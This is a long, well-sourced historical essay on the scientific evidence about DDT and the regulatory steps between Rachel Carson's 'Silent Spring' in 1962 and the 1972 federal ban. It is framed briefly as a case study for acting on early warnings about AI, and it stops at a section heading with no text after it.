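# From warning to ban: the DDT decade, 1962 to 1972, and acting on early evidence of AI dangers

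## What was DDT, and what did Rachel Carson warn of in 1962?

DDT (dichlorodiphenyltrichloroethane) is a synthetic insecticide that came into wide use during the Second World War and was for many years one of the most common pesticides in the United States. In 1962 the American biologist and writer Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a book about the harm that DDT and similar chemicals were doing to wildlife and might be doing to people. In June 1972 the head of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had been founded eighteen months earlier, cancelled nearly all remaining uses of DDT in the country.

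### A cheap insecticide that lasted

A chemist first made DDT in the 1870s, with no use for it in mind. In 1939 Paul Müller, a Swiss chemist, found that it kills insects. It keeps channels in their nerve cells open, so the cells fire uncontrollably until the insect goes into spasms and dies. DDT is a chlorinated hydrocarbon, a compound of carbon, hydrogen and chlorine. It hardly dissolves in water but dissolves well in fat, so animals that swallow it store it in their fat and get rid of it slowly.

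Armies and health services were the first to use DDT. Typhus, which lice carry, broke out in Naples in October 1943. Health teams treated 1.3 million people with the insecticide over three weeks and had the epidemic under control by January 1944, according to *DDT* (2013) by Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues. Against malaria, workers sprayed the inside walls of houses. The malaria parasite needs about twelve days in a mosquito before the mosquito can pass it on, so a mosquito that rests on a treated wall and dies sooner infects nobody. A coat of DDT keeps working for six to twelve months, so one or two sprayings a year were enough. Müller received the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1948.

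By October 1945 Americans could buy DDT for farm and home. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) attributes its popularity to reasonable cost, effectiveness, persistence and versatility. Farmers sprayed it on crops and orchards, the Forest Service used it against the gypsy moth, and the Department of Agriculture advised householders to spray their clothes with it to keep moths away. DDT use in the United States peaked in 1959, at about 80 million pounds. By Carson's figures, American output of all synthetic pesticides rose from 124 million pounds in 1947 to 638 million in 1960.

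DDT's persistence looked like an advantage at the time. Bouwman and colleagues note that the speaker at Müller's prize ceremony treated it as one and mentioned no possible harm to the environment. He did mention flies that had become resistant to DDT, but he saw this as a reason to develop more insecticides.

### The warnings before *Silent Spring*

Most early publicity was enthusiastic. According to American Heritage, one newspaper clipping service collected nearly 21,000 items about DDT in eighteen months of 1944 and 1945, and only a few raised doubts. Government scientists were more cautious. Herbert Calvery, a pharmacologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food safety, voiced concern as early as 1944. The Fish and Wildlife Service began field tests on the side effects of spraying in 1945, two years after American production began, according to DeWitt and George's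 *Pesticide-Wildlife Review* (1959).

Cottam and Higgins (1946), two of the Service's biologists, published the results the next year in *DDT*. In Maryland, aircraft had sprayed 117 acres of forest with two pounds of DDT per acre. Over the following week the number of birds there fell by about 12 percent, compared with 5 percent in an unsprayed area and 10 percent in the adjacent woods. Cottam and Higgins judged these figures too close together to show any effect. Fish fared worse, and dead ones were drifting down the river within hours. In Pennsylvania the dose was five pounds per acre, well above what is needed to control most forest pests. The bird population there fell from 1.6 pairs per acre before the spraying to half a bird per acre by mid-June.

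Cottam and Higgins concluded from these trials that anyone planning to spray should first weigh the value of killing the pest against the harm to other animals. They advised using no more than a fifth of a pound per acre where there were fish or crabs, and less than two pounds per acre to spare birds and mammals. Most of the studies had followed a single spraying, often for only a few weeks, and the two biologists wrote that much remained to be done before anyone could judge the long-term effects. They expected the greatest damage on farmland, where spraying would probably be heavy and where about 80 percent of American game birds lived. The Fish and Wildlife Service (1946) announced the findings in a press release on 18 May and warned that damage to fish and crabs was likely to be widespread and severe unless users kept to the lowest effective doses.

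In 1947 Bradbury Robinson, a physician in a Michigan town where a local company made DDT, warned that heavy farm use would upset natural balances and kill fish and birds. A 1948 rule kept DDT out of dairies. In 1950 FDA scientists said that people had very probably underestimated its hazards, and by 1951 there were published reports of resistant insects. In 1958 Roy Barker of the Illinois Natural History Survey reported that robins were dying from eating contaminated earthworms, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Uses of DDT*. The Forest Service stopped spraying DDT on strips of land beside water in 1957. In 1958 the Department of Agriculture, which licensed DDT for use by others, started to phase it out of its own pest-control programmes.

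Carson was well placed to notice all this. She had worked for the Fish and Wildlife Service as a biologist and then as editor in chief of its publications, so DDT came up regularly in the reading her job required. In 1962 she mostly brought together what was already known. The biologist Edward O. Wilson writes in his afterword to *Silent Spring* that the harms of pesticides were already well documented, but the evidence was scattered across the technical literature and each specialist attended to a narrow part. When *The New Yorker* ran extracts from the book in June 1962, even *Chemical Week*, the industry trade magazine behind *The Chemicals Around Us* (1962), told its readers that Carson's theme was "not new" and that they could not dismiss her as a crank.

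### What Carson claimed

*Silent Spring* (1962) covers many pesticides, and some of its worst stories concern chemicals more poisonous than DDT. Its case against DDT itself is mainly that the substance persists where people put it and that living things then carry it elsewhere. In Carson's best-known example, towns sprayed their elms to stop a beetle that spreads a fatal tree disease. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves, robins ate the earthworms, and the robins died the next spring although nobody had sprayed them. She described a similar case involving gnats in a lake and the birds along its shore. The underlying process is called biomagnification, in which a substance becomes more concentrated at each step of a food chain.

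Carson's second argument was that DDT builds up in soil. It breaks down very slowly, so each treatment adds to what earlier ones left behind. The pounds-per-acre limit advised in 1946 applied only to a single spraying and did not account for this buildup. Carson cited potato fields with up to 15 pounds of DDT per acre and ground under apple trees with as much as 113.

Carson began her discussion of human health with the DDT stored in body fat. Americans with no special exposure carried an average of between 5.3 and 7.4 parts per million, farm workers about 17, and one worker in an insecticide plant 648. Most of it came from food. Hay containing 7 or 8 parts per million could result in milk with 3 parts and, because DDT collects in fat, butter with as much as 65. She reported that government scientists disagreed about whether storage in the body had a limit. Arnold Lehman, the FDA's chief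 pharmacologist, saw no ceiling, while Wayland Hayes of the Public Health Service held that each body reaches a balance and excretes the excess. She thought the dispute made little practical difference because she believed the average person already carried enough to put the liver at risk.

Carson had less evidence that DDT harmed people than that it harmed birds. She had animal experiments, some of which had produced suspicious liver tumours, and accounts of people who fell ill after heavy exposure. For the general population, she pointed to a rise in hepatitis during the 1950s and appealed to common sense, while admitting how hard it is to prove cause and effect in humans. A rise in hepatitis alongside insecticide use is weak support for such a broad claim. According to EPA's later history, opponents of DDT conceded that there might be little evidence of direct harm to people and based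 their case on fish, wildlife and the food chain.

Carson's point about resistance would have held even if DDT had harmed only insects. Spraying kills the susceptible insects and leaves the hardier ones to breed, so farmers and health workers need more of the chemical, or a deadlier one, and the cycle repeats. Carson accepted that societies must fight the diseases insects carry, but she objected that careless mass spraying was making insecticides less effective for that purpose. She noted that resistant mosquitoes already threatened malaria programmes, and passed on a Dutch plant-protection official's advice to spray as little as possible.

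Carson was hardest on officials. In 1957 the Department of Agriculture announced a campaign to eradicate the imported fire ant across some 20 million acres of the South. State conservation departments and ecologists asked for research first, but the Department went ahead in 1958 and treated a million acres in the first year with dieldrin and heptachlor, both much more toxic than DDT. Birds and livestock died. The ants came back, and an entomologist in Louisiana reported more infested land than at the start. By Carson's figures, the campaign cost about $3.50 an acre, while treating the mounds one by one cost about a dollar. Wilson, who had studied the ant for the state of Alabama, agrees with her about the programme in his afterword. He writes that the ant was a real nuisance but never a pest on the scale of the boll weevil.

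Carson also criticized the FDA for setting limits that nobody could enforce, which she thought gave people a false sense of safety. The agency set legal limits for residues on food, including 7 parts per million for DDT, but it had fewer than 600 inspectors for all its work and could check far less than 1 percent of the produce that crossed state lines. It allowed no pesticide residue in milk, yet a third of the 461 dairy samples it tested in 1960 contained some. Both criticisms raised the issue of consent. People were bearing a risk that others had calculated for them, mostly without being told, and she argued that they had a right to know.

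### What she asked for

Carson did not ask for a ban on DDT or on insecticides in general. "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used," she wrote in the second chapter of *Silent Spring*. The belief that she wanted a ban still spread quickly. She answered it in a speech to the Women's National Press Club in December 1962, which appears in Library of America's *From Rachel Carson* (2018). She said that she favoured insect control where it was appropriate, but objected to current methods because they worked badly and had very damaging side effects.

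Carson stopped short of calling for a ban, but she asked for much more than careful spraying. She wanted the FDA to allow no residues of chlorinated hydrocarbons or other highly toxic insecticides in food, and she wanted many more inspectors to enforce the rule. She believed farmers could manage this with a little more care. But DDT stays in soil so long that it is hard to see how they could have kept using it widely on food crops under such a rule.

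In the longer term, Carson wanted to replace the chemicals. Less persistent insecticides made from plants, such as the pyrethrins, were already on sale. She also described biological methods, such as using bacteria that sicken only certain insects, introducing predators to eat a pest, and releasing sterilised males, which mate without producing young until the population collapses. The idea of releasing sterilised males came from Edward Knipling, who ran insect research at the Department of Agriculture, which funded some of the alternatives she recommended even though she attacked it.

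### The law in force

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 governed pesticides such as DDT. It replaced a 1910 law that had mainly protected farmers from fraudulent products, and some of that outlook survived. According to Distillations' *Loud and Clear*, pesticide regulation was chiefly concerned with whether a product worked until *Silent Spring* appeared. A manufacturer needed a registration, in effect a federal licence, before it could sell a pesticide across state lines. The Department of Agriculture granted registrations until EPA took over in December 1970. Each registration covered particular uses, such as DDT on cabbages or against house flies, so officials could withdraw one use without affecting the others.

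By the time DDT came under formal challenge, officials could end a pesticide's registration in two ways. Cancellation was slow because the manufacturer could contest it and ask for a scientific advisory committee or a public hearing. The manufacturer could also keep selling the product until the case was over. Suspension stopped sales at once, but the regulator could order it only if it found an imminent hazard to the public. In early 1971 EPA opened cancellation proceedings against every remaining use of DDT but refused to suspend any of them, so companies kept selling it during the case.

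Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now also face early signs of danger, and experts disagree about what those signs mean. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) drew on DDT and other past hazards for guidance on newer technologies such as mobile phones and genetically modified organisms, but not on AI. How much the DDT case can help with AI depends first on why the ban came ten years after the warning.

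## What did scientists know about DDT in 1962, and what had they learned by 1972?

The simplest explanation for the ten years between Carson's book and the ban is that officials were waiting for the science. Testing that explanation means separating what researchers had shown when Carson published from what they found later. EPA did much of this sorting after the ban, at the request of a congressional committee. Its *DDT: A Review of Scientific and Economic Aspects* (1975) examines the findings behind the ban one by one. EPA was checking its own work, and no other federal agency reviewed the result, so the review's conclusions deserve less weight than the studies it describes.

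### Dead robins and poisoned grebes

The strongest evidence in 1962 concerned birds that had died of poisoning. Roy Barker had analysed the soil, worms and robins under sprayed elms, and Buckley gives his results in *Environmental Effects of DDT*, a case study for the US National Academies. The soil contained up to 18 parts per million (ppm) of DDT, the earthworms 53 to 204 ppm, and the dead robins up to 3 milligrams each. Robins in treated areas died with the tremors typical of DDT poisoning.

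Scientists were less sure whether spraying reduced bird populations for long. In an experiment published in 1951, researchers treated the same area with DDT every year for four years. Three species declined substantially, but 23 showed no detectable change. In a later experiment, which Buckley also describes, biologists removed half or more of the songbirds from 40 acres of Maryland forest early in the nesting season, and newcomers replaced them within a few days. Counts of singing males after spraying could therefore miss many deaths. The count in the Maryland trial of 1945, which fell by only 12 percent, may have missed deaths for this reason.

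Evidence from Clear Lake in California, the gnat-infested lake in Carson's book, came closer to showing the loss of a whole population. In the late 1940s, and again in 1954 and 1957, the local mosquito district treated the lake with DDD, a close relative of DDT that also forms when DDT breaks down. The lake's grebes, fish-eating water birds, fell from 1,000 pairs to 20 within a year, according to Time's *Return of the Grebe*. UC Davis, whose scientists have studied the lake, describes this as the first discovery that pesticides were affecting bird populations. Hunt and Bischoff published measurements in 1960, which Buckley reproduces. The last column here shows each figure divided by the concentration in the water.

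| Where the DDD was | Concentration (ppm) | Multiple of the water |
|---|---|---|
| Lake water, just after treatment | 0.02 | 1 |
| Plankton | 10 | 500 |
| Fat of plankton-eating fish | 903 | about 45,000 |
| Fat of predatory fish | 2,690 | about 135,000 |
| Fat of grebes | 2,134 | about 107,000 |

This became the standard example of biomagnification, though the numbers are less tidy than the usual account. Most of the increase happened low in the food chain, and the grebes had slightly less DDD in their fat than the predatory fish. The jump from plankton to fish is also partly an effect of measurement, because DDD collects in fat and the fish figures are for fat alone, while the plankton figure is not. EPA's 1975 review gives a calculated concentration of 0.143 ppm in the water and about 1,600 ppm in the grebes' fat, or about 11,000 times as much. The two accounts differ by a factor of ten,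 but in both the concentration was far higher in the grebes' fat than in the water.

A cleaner example, involving DDT itself, came from Lake Michigan in 1966. *Organochlorine Pesticides in the Environment* (Stickel 1968), a federal review of the research, reports 0.014 ppm of DDT and its breakdown products in the mud, 0.41 in small crustaceans, 3.4 in the fish that gulls were eating and 99 in the gulls' breast muscle. The concentration rose by a factor of 8 to 29 at each step. Yet the twelve gulls seemed healthy, so a high residue did not by itself prove harm.

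Stickel warned that the real process was far more complicated than a simple climb up the food chain. Later laboratory work supports her. Young lake trout exposed to DDT for 90 days accumulated 0.42 ppm from water alone, 0.46 ppm from food alone, and 0.80 ppm from both together. About half of the DDT came directly from the water, though a bird that eats the trout takes in the DDT whichever way it entered the fish.

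It was often hard to tell which chemical had killed a particular bird. More than 1,100 fish-eating birds died at the Tule Lake refuge in California between 1960 and 1962, and *Insecticide contaminations in wetland habitats and their effects on fish-eating birds* (1966) traces the deaths to toxaphene, a different insecticide that had drained off nearby farms. In *Historical and Recent Breeding of the Western Grebe and Clark's Grebe*, Hayes, McIntosh and colleagues (2022) treat DDD as the suspected cause of the grebe deaths but note that mercury poisoning may also have contributed.

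### The studies of people

There was much less evidence about people, but it looked reassuring. In 1956 Wayland Hayes began a study of 24 prison volunteers. Four received no DDT, six took 3.5 milligrams a day and fourteen took 35 milligrams a day, for 21.5 months. DDT concentrations in their fat reached 280 ppm, about forty times the public average Carson gave. According to EPA's 1975 review, the study recorded no tumours. Doctors who examined 40 men from DDT plants in 1958 found no cancer either.

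These studies were too small and too short to provide much evidence about cancer. Only 17 of the 40 workers had been exposed for five years or more, and supervision of the volunteers ended four or five years after the study began. If heavy exposure had given cancer to one man in fifty by the time of the examination, the chance of finding no case among 40 men would still have been about 45 percent (0.98^40). A 1967 study of 35 workers with 11 to 19 years of exposure also found no cancer, but it too was small. Researchers also had no DDT-free group to compare the workers with, since everyone carried some DDT.

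The body gets rid of DDT slowly. More than three years after the dosing stopped, the volunteers who had taken the higher dose still had 57 ppm in their fat. Nobody showed that this harmed them, but stored DDT could kill birds. In an experiment published in 1972, cowbirds survived either a diet containing DDT or a period of short rations, but some died when they had both. As the birds burned their fat, the DDT moved to their brains, where its concentration rose from about 5 ppm to 61 ppm. This helps explain why birds sometimes died long after a spraying, for example during migration.

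### Residues where nobody had sprayed

In the late 1950s chemists found DDT in a shark's liver. Buckley recalls that they first blamed a contaminated sample, then wondered whether the substance occurred naturally, and then assumed that someone had dumped DDT in that part of the sea. Further tests detected DDT in sharks and other marine fish over a wide area. By 1966 researchers had also reported it in animals from the Antarctic.

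These findings changed the remedy that was needed. DDT was turning up thousands of miles from any farm and staying there for years, so more careful spraying could not solve the problem. Buckley concludes that most uses would have had to stop. Better rules for spraying elms might have been enough if the only harm had been dead robins under the sprayed trees.

Some of the early measurements were wrong. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen found that PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, were interfering with tests for DDT, so older figures for DDT in wildlife may be too high. Laboratory experiments also caused alarm by showing that DDT reduced photosynthesis in several species of phytoplankton, the drifting algae that feed much of the ocean. In one experiment, their oxygen output fell by almost 90 percent. EPA accepted the result in its 1975 review, but it probably has little bearing on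 conditions at sea, because the open ocean contained only minute amounts of DDT.

The evidence on fish was firmer. Scientists had known since the trials of 1945 that DDT could kill fish, and in 1964 researchers showed that it could also stop fish from reproducing. Lake trout from Lake George in New York were laying eggs that contained at least 2.9 ppm of DDT and its breakdown products. The eggs hatched, but the young fish died.

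### Thin eggshells

In 1962 nobody had yet connected DDT with thin eggshells. The discovery began when Derek Ratcliffe, a British biologist, kept finding broken eggs in peregrine falcon nests. In *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey*, Ratcliffe (1967) compared older nest records with recent ones. Observers had found broken eggs in 3 of 109 peregrine nests (about 3 percent) between 1904 and 1950, and in 47 of 168 (about 28 percent) between 1951 and 1966. The proportion also rose in golden eagles, from 2 of 35 nests to 12 of 48, and in sparrowhawks, from 1 of 24 to 8 of 27.

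Ratcliffe then needed to know whether the shells had become weaker. Museums and private collectors held eggs from before the war, but these were empty shells with a small hole in them, and he could not break them to measure their thickness. Birds Outside My Window's *How Museums Saved the Peregrine Falcon* (2017) describes his solution, which was to weigh each shell and correct for the size of the egg:

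shell index = weight of shell (mg) ÷ [length (mm) × breadth (mm)]

If two eggs are the same size, the one with the heavier shell has the thicker shell. Ratcliffe plotted an index of shell weight relative to egg size, by date, for eggs going back to about 1900, according to Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey*. In Britain, the index began to fall in 1947.

Ratcliffe's fuller study three years later, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness*, reported that relative shell weight had fallen by 19.1 percent in peregrines, 17.2 percent in sparrowhawks and 9.9 percent in golden eagles. It had fallen by between about 5 and 13 percent in six other species and had not changed significantly in eight more, including the buzzard, the raven and the guillemot. In peregrines and sparrowhawks the decline began in 1946–47, just as DDT was coming into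 general use. Within Britain, shells had thinned most where birds carried the most residues of DDT and similar chemicals.

This was good evidence that something in the environment had changed, but it did not identify DDT as the cause. Lindane, another insecticide, came into use in the same years. Ratcliffe thought that dieldrin-type insecticides, introduced after 1955, had probably made the thinning worse and that PCBs could have added to it. Thin shells also did not account for the whole decline of the birds. Peregrine and sparrowhawk numbers crashed only after 1955, about eight years after the shells became thin, and Ratcliffe attributed the crash largely to unusually high adult mortality. Poor breeding may have contributed, and it would have kept the birds from recovering.

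Americans soon found the same pattern. *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds* (Hickey and Anderson, 1968) reported that the shells of three declining American birds of prey had become at least 19 percent thinner, beginning in 1947. It also included chemical evidence that did not depend on dates, since herring gull eggs collected in five states in 1967 had thinner shells where residues were higher. Stickel's federal review, published the same year and covering research up to about February 1968, still said only that DDT had been "suggested" as an indirect cause of thin shells.

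The chemical industry objected that the thinning had started too soon after DDT went on sale for DDT to be the cause. The toxicologist David Peakall later answered this by filling old peregrine eggshells with solvent and analysing what came out. He found enough DDE, the long-lasting substance DDT breaks down into, to explain significant thinning in British eggs from 1946 and Californian eggs from 1948.

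### From coincidence to cause

Feeding experiments could test whether DDE thinned eggshells while other conditions stayed the same. Before the ban, the Patuxent and Denver wildlife research centres and the University of Wisconsin had all run such experiments. Mallards, American kestrels and ring doves laid eggs with thinner shells when fed DDE. Chickens and their relatives, such as quail, showed little or no effect, so a laboratory that tested only poultry would have concluded that DDE was harmless to eggs.

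Two experiments with black ducks show how much the method of incubation could affect the results. In the first, published in 1971, researchers put the eggs in incubators, and 11 percent of those from ducks fed DDE cracked, compared with 2.2 percent of the others. In the second, the same researchers let the ducks sit on their own eggs. Well over half of the DDE group's eggs cracked and only about 19 percent hatched, compared with 86 percent in the control group. The DDE group's food contained 3 ppm of DDE, and their eggshells were 22 percent thinner than normal. The second experiment was not published until 1973, so the laboratory work available in 1972 probably understated the damage.

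In the wild, researchers found that each doubling of the DDE in an egg thinned the shell by roughly the same amount. But species differed greatly in their tolerance. Brown pelican eggshells were 15 percent thinner at 4 to 5 ppm of DDE, while herring gull eggshells were no thinner at that level and only 11 percent thinner at 80 ppm. A later comparison of captive kestrels with wild ones near Ithaca, New York, showed the same relation between DDE and thinning in both groups, which is good evidence that the laboratory results applied in the wild.

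The most extreme case came from Anacapa Island, off southern California. In 1969 brown pelicans there made 1,272 attempts to nest and hatched at most five young. Eggs collapsed under the parents' weight, and the shells of these eggs were on average 53 percent thinner than shells from before 1943. This is very strong evidence of what DDE does to pelicans, but weaker evidence against farm spraying, because most of the DDT in those waters apparently came from a factory that discharged its waste into the Los Angeles sewers.

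Nobody could yet explain how DDE made shells thin. The favourite theory of the early 1970s, which turned out to be wrong, was that it blocked carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that helps form the shell's calcium carbonate. In the test tube, DDT had clumped together and carried the enzyme out of solution, which made the enzyme appear to stop working. When researchers used ultrasound to keep both in suspension, the effect disappeared. They also found that affected ducks and doves had normal blood calcium, so the problem had to be in the gland that forms the shell.

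In 1975, three years after the ban, Miller and colleagues reported that DDE strongly inhibits a different enzyme, calcium ATPase, which appears to pump calcium from the blood into the forming shell. In ducks, as little as 0.2 ppm of DDE in the gland had an effect. Further tests found little or no inhibition in chickens, which would explain why their shells stayed thick. EPA's 1975 review calls this a plausible explanation.

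In 1974, researchers filled another gap in the evidence by giving mallards and quail fifteen common pollutants, among them dieldrin, lead and a PCB. Several thinned eggshells for a few days while the birds were visibly ill. Only DDE kept thinning shells for all 18 days of the study in birds that seemed well. Together with the field studies, this makes the case against DDE very strong, although some of the evidence came after the 1972 decision.

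### Tumours in mice

Scientists had seen signs of a possible link between DDT and cancer before *Silent Spring*. In a study published in 1947, 81 rats fed DDT lived at least 18 months. Four of them had low-grade liver cancers, and another eleven had abnormal liver nodules. The control rats had neither. But the study used few animals at each dose, and most of the exposed rats died too early to be informative.

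A 1969 mouse study by Innes and colleagues drew much more attention. They gave DDT to 18 males and 18 females from each of two crossbred strains. The mice received 46.4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight by stomach tube at seven days old, the same amount daily until they were four weeks old, and then food containing 140 ppm of DDT until they were 81 weeks old. In one strain, 11 of the 18 males developed liver tumours, compared with 8 of 79 untreated males. In the other, 7 of 18 did, compared with 5 of 90. The differences among females were smaller.

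Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The argument was over what they meant for people, partly because the infant mice had received such large doses. At the start, they were given roughly 90 times the highest dose in the prison study, which was about half a milligram per kilogram a day. But in another 1969 study, 683 mice ate food containing only 3 ppm of DDT, and 16.9 percent of them developed lung cancers, compared with 1.2 percent of the controls.

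The scientists who advised EPA in 1972 agreed that DDT caused liver tumours in mice, but disagreed about whether such tumours would eventually become malignant. In a large 1972 study, 22 percent of untreated male mice had liver tumours, compared with 46 percent of those given 2 ppm of DDT and 80 percent of those given 250 ppm. Females showed a clear increase only at the higher doses. Four of the tumours in treated mice had spread to other organs, which suggests that at least some were malignant.

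Tests on other species did not settle the matter. Later rat studies were inconsistent, and in one, lung tumours were more common at 80 ppm than among the controls but absent at 200 ppm. Tests on hamsters, dogs and monkeys found no clear increase in tumours, but they were too small or too short to rule one out. Supporters of the mouse test could point to a survey of 58 chemicals, in which all seven known or suspected causes of human cancer also caused liver tumours in mice. This shows that the mouse test detects dangerous chemicals, but not how often it also gives positive results for harmless ones, which was the question for DDT.

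Studies of human tissue had conflicting results. In one, 292 cancer patients had an average of 9.6 ppm of DDT and DDE in their fat, and 396 patients with other diseases had 9.4 ppm. In another, people who had died of cancer had about twice as much DDT as the controls. Illness can itself change what the body stores, so neither result proves much. In its 1975 review, EPA concluded that DDT causes cancer in mice and is a "potential carcinogen in man", but acknowledged that valid studies of people were still lacking.

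### What was available when Carson wrote

Scientists already had good evidence in 1962 that DDT lasted for years, moved through food chains and killed birds. That was enough to justify much tighter limits on spraying elms and forests. The case for ending nearly all uses relied more on later findings of thin eggshells and distant residues, which showed that DDT was harming birds across whole regions, not only where people sprayed it. Buckley thinks the collapse of birds at the top of their food chains was probably the most important effect. Most of the evidence linking that collapse to DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, appeared between 1967 and 1972.

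Scientists could have learned some of this much sooner. British eggshells had been thin since 1947, collections held the eggs, and Ratcliffe's index required only a balance and a ruler. Nobody had a reason to weigh the shells until he noticed the broken eggs. Proving that DDE was responsible took chemical analysis and years of feeding trials, but the thinning could have been detected fifteen years before Carson's book.

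EPA reviewed nearly 500 articles on fish and wildlife published after the hearing and found nothing that overturned the 1972 findings in that area. The table shows the status of each claim at four dates.

| Claim | 1962 | 1967 | 1972 | EPA's review, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT lasts for years and travels far | Shown in soil; first traces in ocean fish | Found in Antarctic animals | Found almost everywhere | Confirmed; levels falling in many animals |
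| It builds up along food chains | Shown for robins, and for DDD at Clear Lake | Shown for DDT in Lake Michigan | Well established | Confirmed; fish also absorb much of it from water |
| It kills birds | Shown where spraying was heavy | Reported from many countries | Stored DDT shown to kill underfed birds | Confirmed |
| It kills fish and their young | Fish kills well known | Deaths of young trout linked to DDT in eggs | Well established | Confirmed |
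| DDE thins eggshells and reduces breeding | Not suspected | Thinning found in Britain; DDT a suspect | Strong support from museum, field and feeding studies | Confirmed; no other chemical tested had so lasting an effect |
| How DDE thins shells | Not yet a question | Unknown | Several theories, none proved | Main theory rejected; blocked calcium pump plausible |
| DDT causes tumours in laboratory animals | Liver tumours in a few rats | Still little evidence | Shown in mice; malignancy disputed | Confirmed in several strains of mice; other species unclear |
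| DDT causes cancer in people | No cases in small, short studies | No cases in a small study of long-term workers | Unknown | Unknown; "potential" cause |

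## Why did a federal ban take ten years?

Between 1962 and 1972, Congress changed the pesticide law, the Department of the Interior told its staff to avoid DDT, several states restricted it, and the Department of Agriculture issued cancellation notices for dozens of uses. But ending the uses for which farmers still bought most of their DDT took ten years. According to EPA's regulatory history, cotton accounted for over 80 percent of the DDT used in the country in 1970–72, and peanuts and soybeans accounted for most of the rest. EPA issued its notices covering cotton only in January 1971, under a court order.

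### A law that left products on sale, 1962 to 1964

When Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, the Department of Agriculture could not keep a pesticide off the market by refusing to register it. If the manufacturer then demanded registration in writing, the Department had to register the product "under protest", and nothing on the label showed this. The Department could then only report the matter to a federal prosecutor, as the federal appeals court in Washington later explained in a ruling on DDT, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Circuit, 1971). The government therefore carried the burden of proof, and sales continued while it gathered the proof.

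After Carson's articles appeared, the President's Science Advisory Committee reviewed pesticides. President Kennedy released its report, *Use of Pesticides*, on 15 May 1963. It was the first of four official reports that bear on DDT. "Elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal," the panel wrote. It advised federal agencies to begin by restricting large-scale spraying except against disease carriers, and it wanted officials to restrict a pesticide wherever there was "reasonable doubt" of its safety. But the panel set no date for the goal, and it held that pesticide use had to continue to keep the country's gains in food and health.

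The panel found weaknesses besides protest registration. The registration procedures mainly protected people and domestic animals, and the panel thought Congress would have to affirm that the law also covered fish and wildlife. This was very important for DDT because the best evidence against it concerned birds. A federal board reviewed the government's spraying programmes, but its members came from the departments that ran those programmes, and it had never recommended ending one. The government spent about $20 million on pest control in 1962 but set aside nothing for field studies of what the spraying did to other animals.

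Senate hearings under Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened the day after the report came out. Carson testified in June and urged the senators to make a start "in this session of Congress". The hearings did not produce a law against persistent pesticides. The parent committee did not publish its report until 1966, two years after Carson's death, and it stressed the need to balance benefits against risks.

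Congress fixed one problem quickly when it ended protest registration in May 1964, a change the Department of Agriculture had wanted. From then on the Department could refuse or cancel a registration, and the manufacturer had to show that the product was safe. Leonor Sullivan, a congresswoman who supported the change, argued in the House that great damage could occur while the government was still collecting data. The new law only partly addressed her concern, because sales still continued while a manufacturer contested a cancellation.

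### A power left unused, 1964 to 1967

The Department issued its first cancellation notice for DDT in November 1967, three and a half years after Congress gave it the power. It published its first regulations on the cancellation procedure only in August 1969.

Warnings continued in the meantime. In November 1964 President Johnson's Task Force on Environmental Pollution (1964) reported that pesticides had "probably caused or contributed to" recent steep declines in eagles, ospreys and related birds. This was nearly three years before Ratcliffe published his eggshell measurements. Johnson kept the group on as a panel of his Science Advisory Committee, which published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* in November 1965. EPA counts this as the second of the four reports, though it covered pollution of every kind, not just pesticides.

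The Department then asked for another study. George Mehren, an assistant secretary of agriculture, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences on 29 November 1966. He referred to the goal set in 1963 and asked what the latest residue measurements meant for food, people and the environment. According to the preface to the National Research Council's *Report of Committee on Persistent Pesticides*, the committee first met in December 1967, more than a year after Mehren's letter. It reported in May 1969.

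This may have been diligence or stalling, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. Important evidence did appear while the committee was sitting, but the 1964 law did not require the Department to wait for it. The Department had also already learned to manage largely without DDT in its own work, though it continued to license the chemical for farmers. According to EPA's history, the Department sprayed 4.9 million acres with DDT in 1957 and just over 100,000 acres in 1967.

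### Minor uses and state battles, 1967 to 1969

When the Department began to cancel registrations, it did so one use at a time. The dates come from EPA's history and the notes to the 1971 court ruling.

| Notice issued | Uses covered |
|---|---|
| November 1967 | House flies and roaches |
| By May 1968 | Alfalfa and various food crops |
| March 1969 | Cabbage and lettuce |
| November 1969 | Shade trees, tobacco, water areas, house and garden |
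| August 1970 | 50 food crops, livestock, lumber, buildings, flowers and ornamental turf |
| January 1971 (EPA, under court order) | Everything left, including cotton, citrus and certain vegetables |

The list is long, but the actions before the last row did not affect most DDT use by weight. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974), a commentary that plainly sides with the environmental groups, calls the four uses listed for November 1969 "all insignificant". That is fair about quantity but too harsh on the shade trees, since spraying elms had killed the robins Carson wrote about.

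Opponents of DDT had few ways to challenge it in Washington, so they started locally. Landowners on Long Island had sued over aerial spraying in 1957 and lost. In 1966 a lawyer there, Victor Yannacone, sued the county mosquito commission with the help of local scientists and won a temporary halt to its use of DDT. Yannacone and the scientists founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) the next year.

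EDF's largest case before it turned to the federal government was in Wisconsin. State law let citizens ask an agency for a formal ruling on how a law applied, and in October 1968 a local conservation group asked whether DDT counted as a water pollutant. The hearing opened in Madison that December and ended in May 1969. Yannacone called ecologists to trace DDT from sprayed land through water and food chains to birds, and Lucille Stickel presented new experiments linking DDE to thin eggshells. Yannacone and the manufacturers' lawyers could cross-examine each other's witnesses. Harry Hays, the head of the Department of Agriculture's registration office, conceded under questioning that his office relied on safety data from the manufacturers.

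The examiner, Maurice Van Susteren, ruled in May 1970 that DDT polluted Wisconsin's waters. The state legislature had already acted against DDT by then, so the ruling changed little. The hearing mattered more as preparation, because it gave EDF a body of sworn testimony and its scientists learned how to defend their work against hostile lawyers.

Other states acted at about the same time. In January 1969, Arizona suspended farm use of DDT for a year, and Michigan cancelled most sales that April, soon after federal inspectors seized Lake Michigan salmon for high DDT residues. EPA's history lists eight states that outlawed DDT except in emergencies and eighteen more that limited it. Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas are on neither list. State action was therefore weakest in much of the cotton belt, where farmers used the most DDT.

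### Reports that did not quite agree

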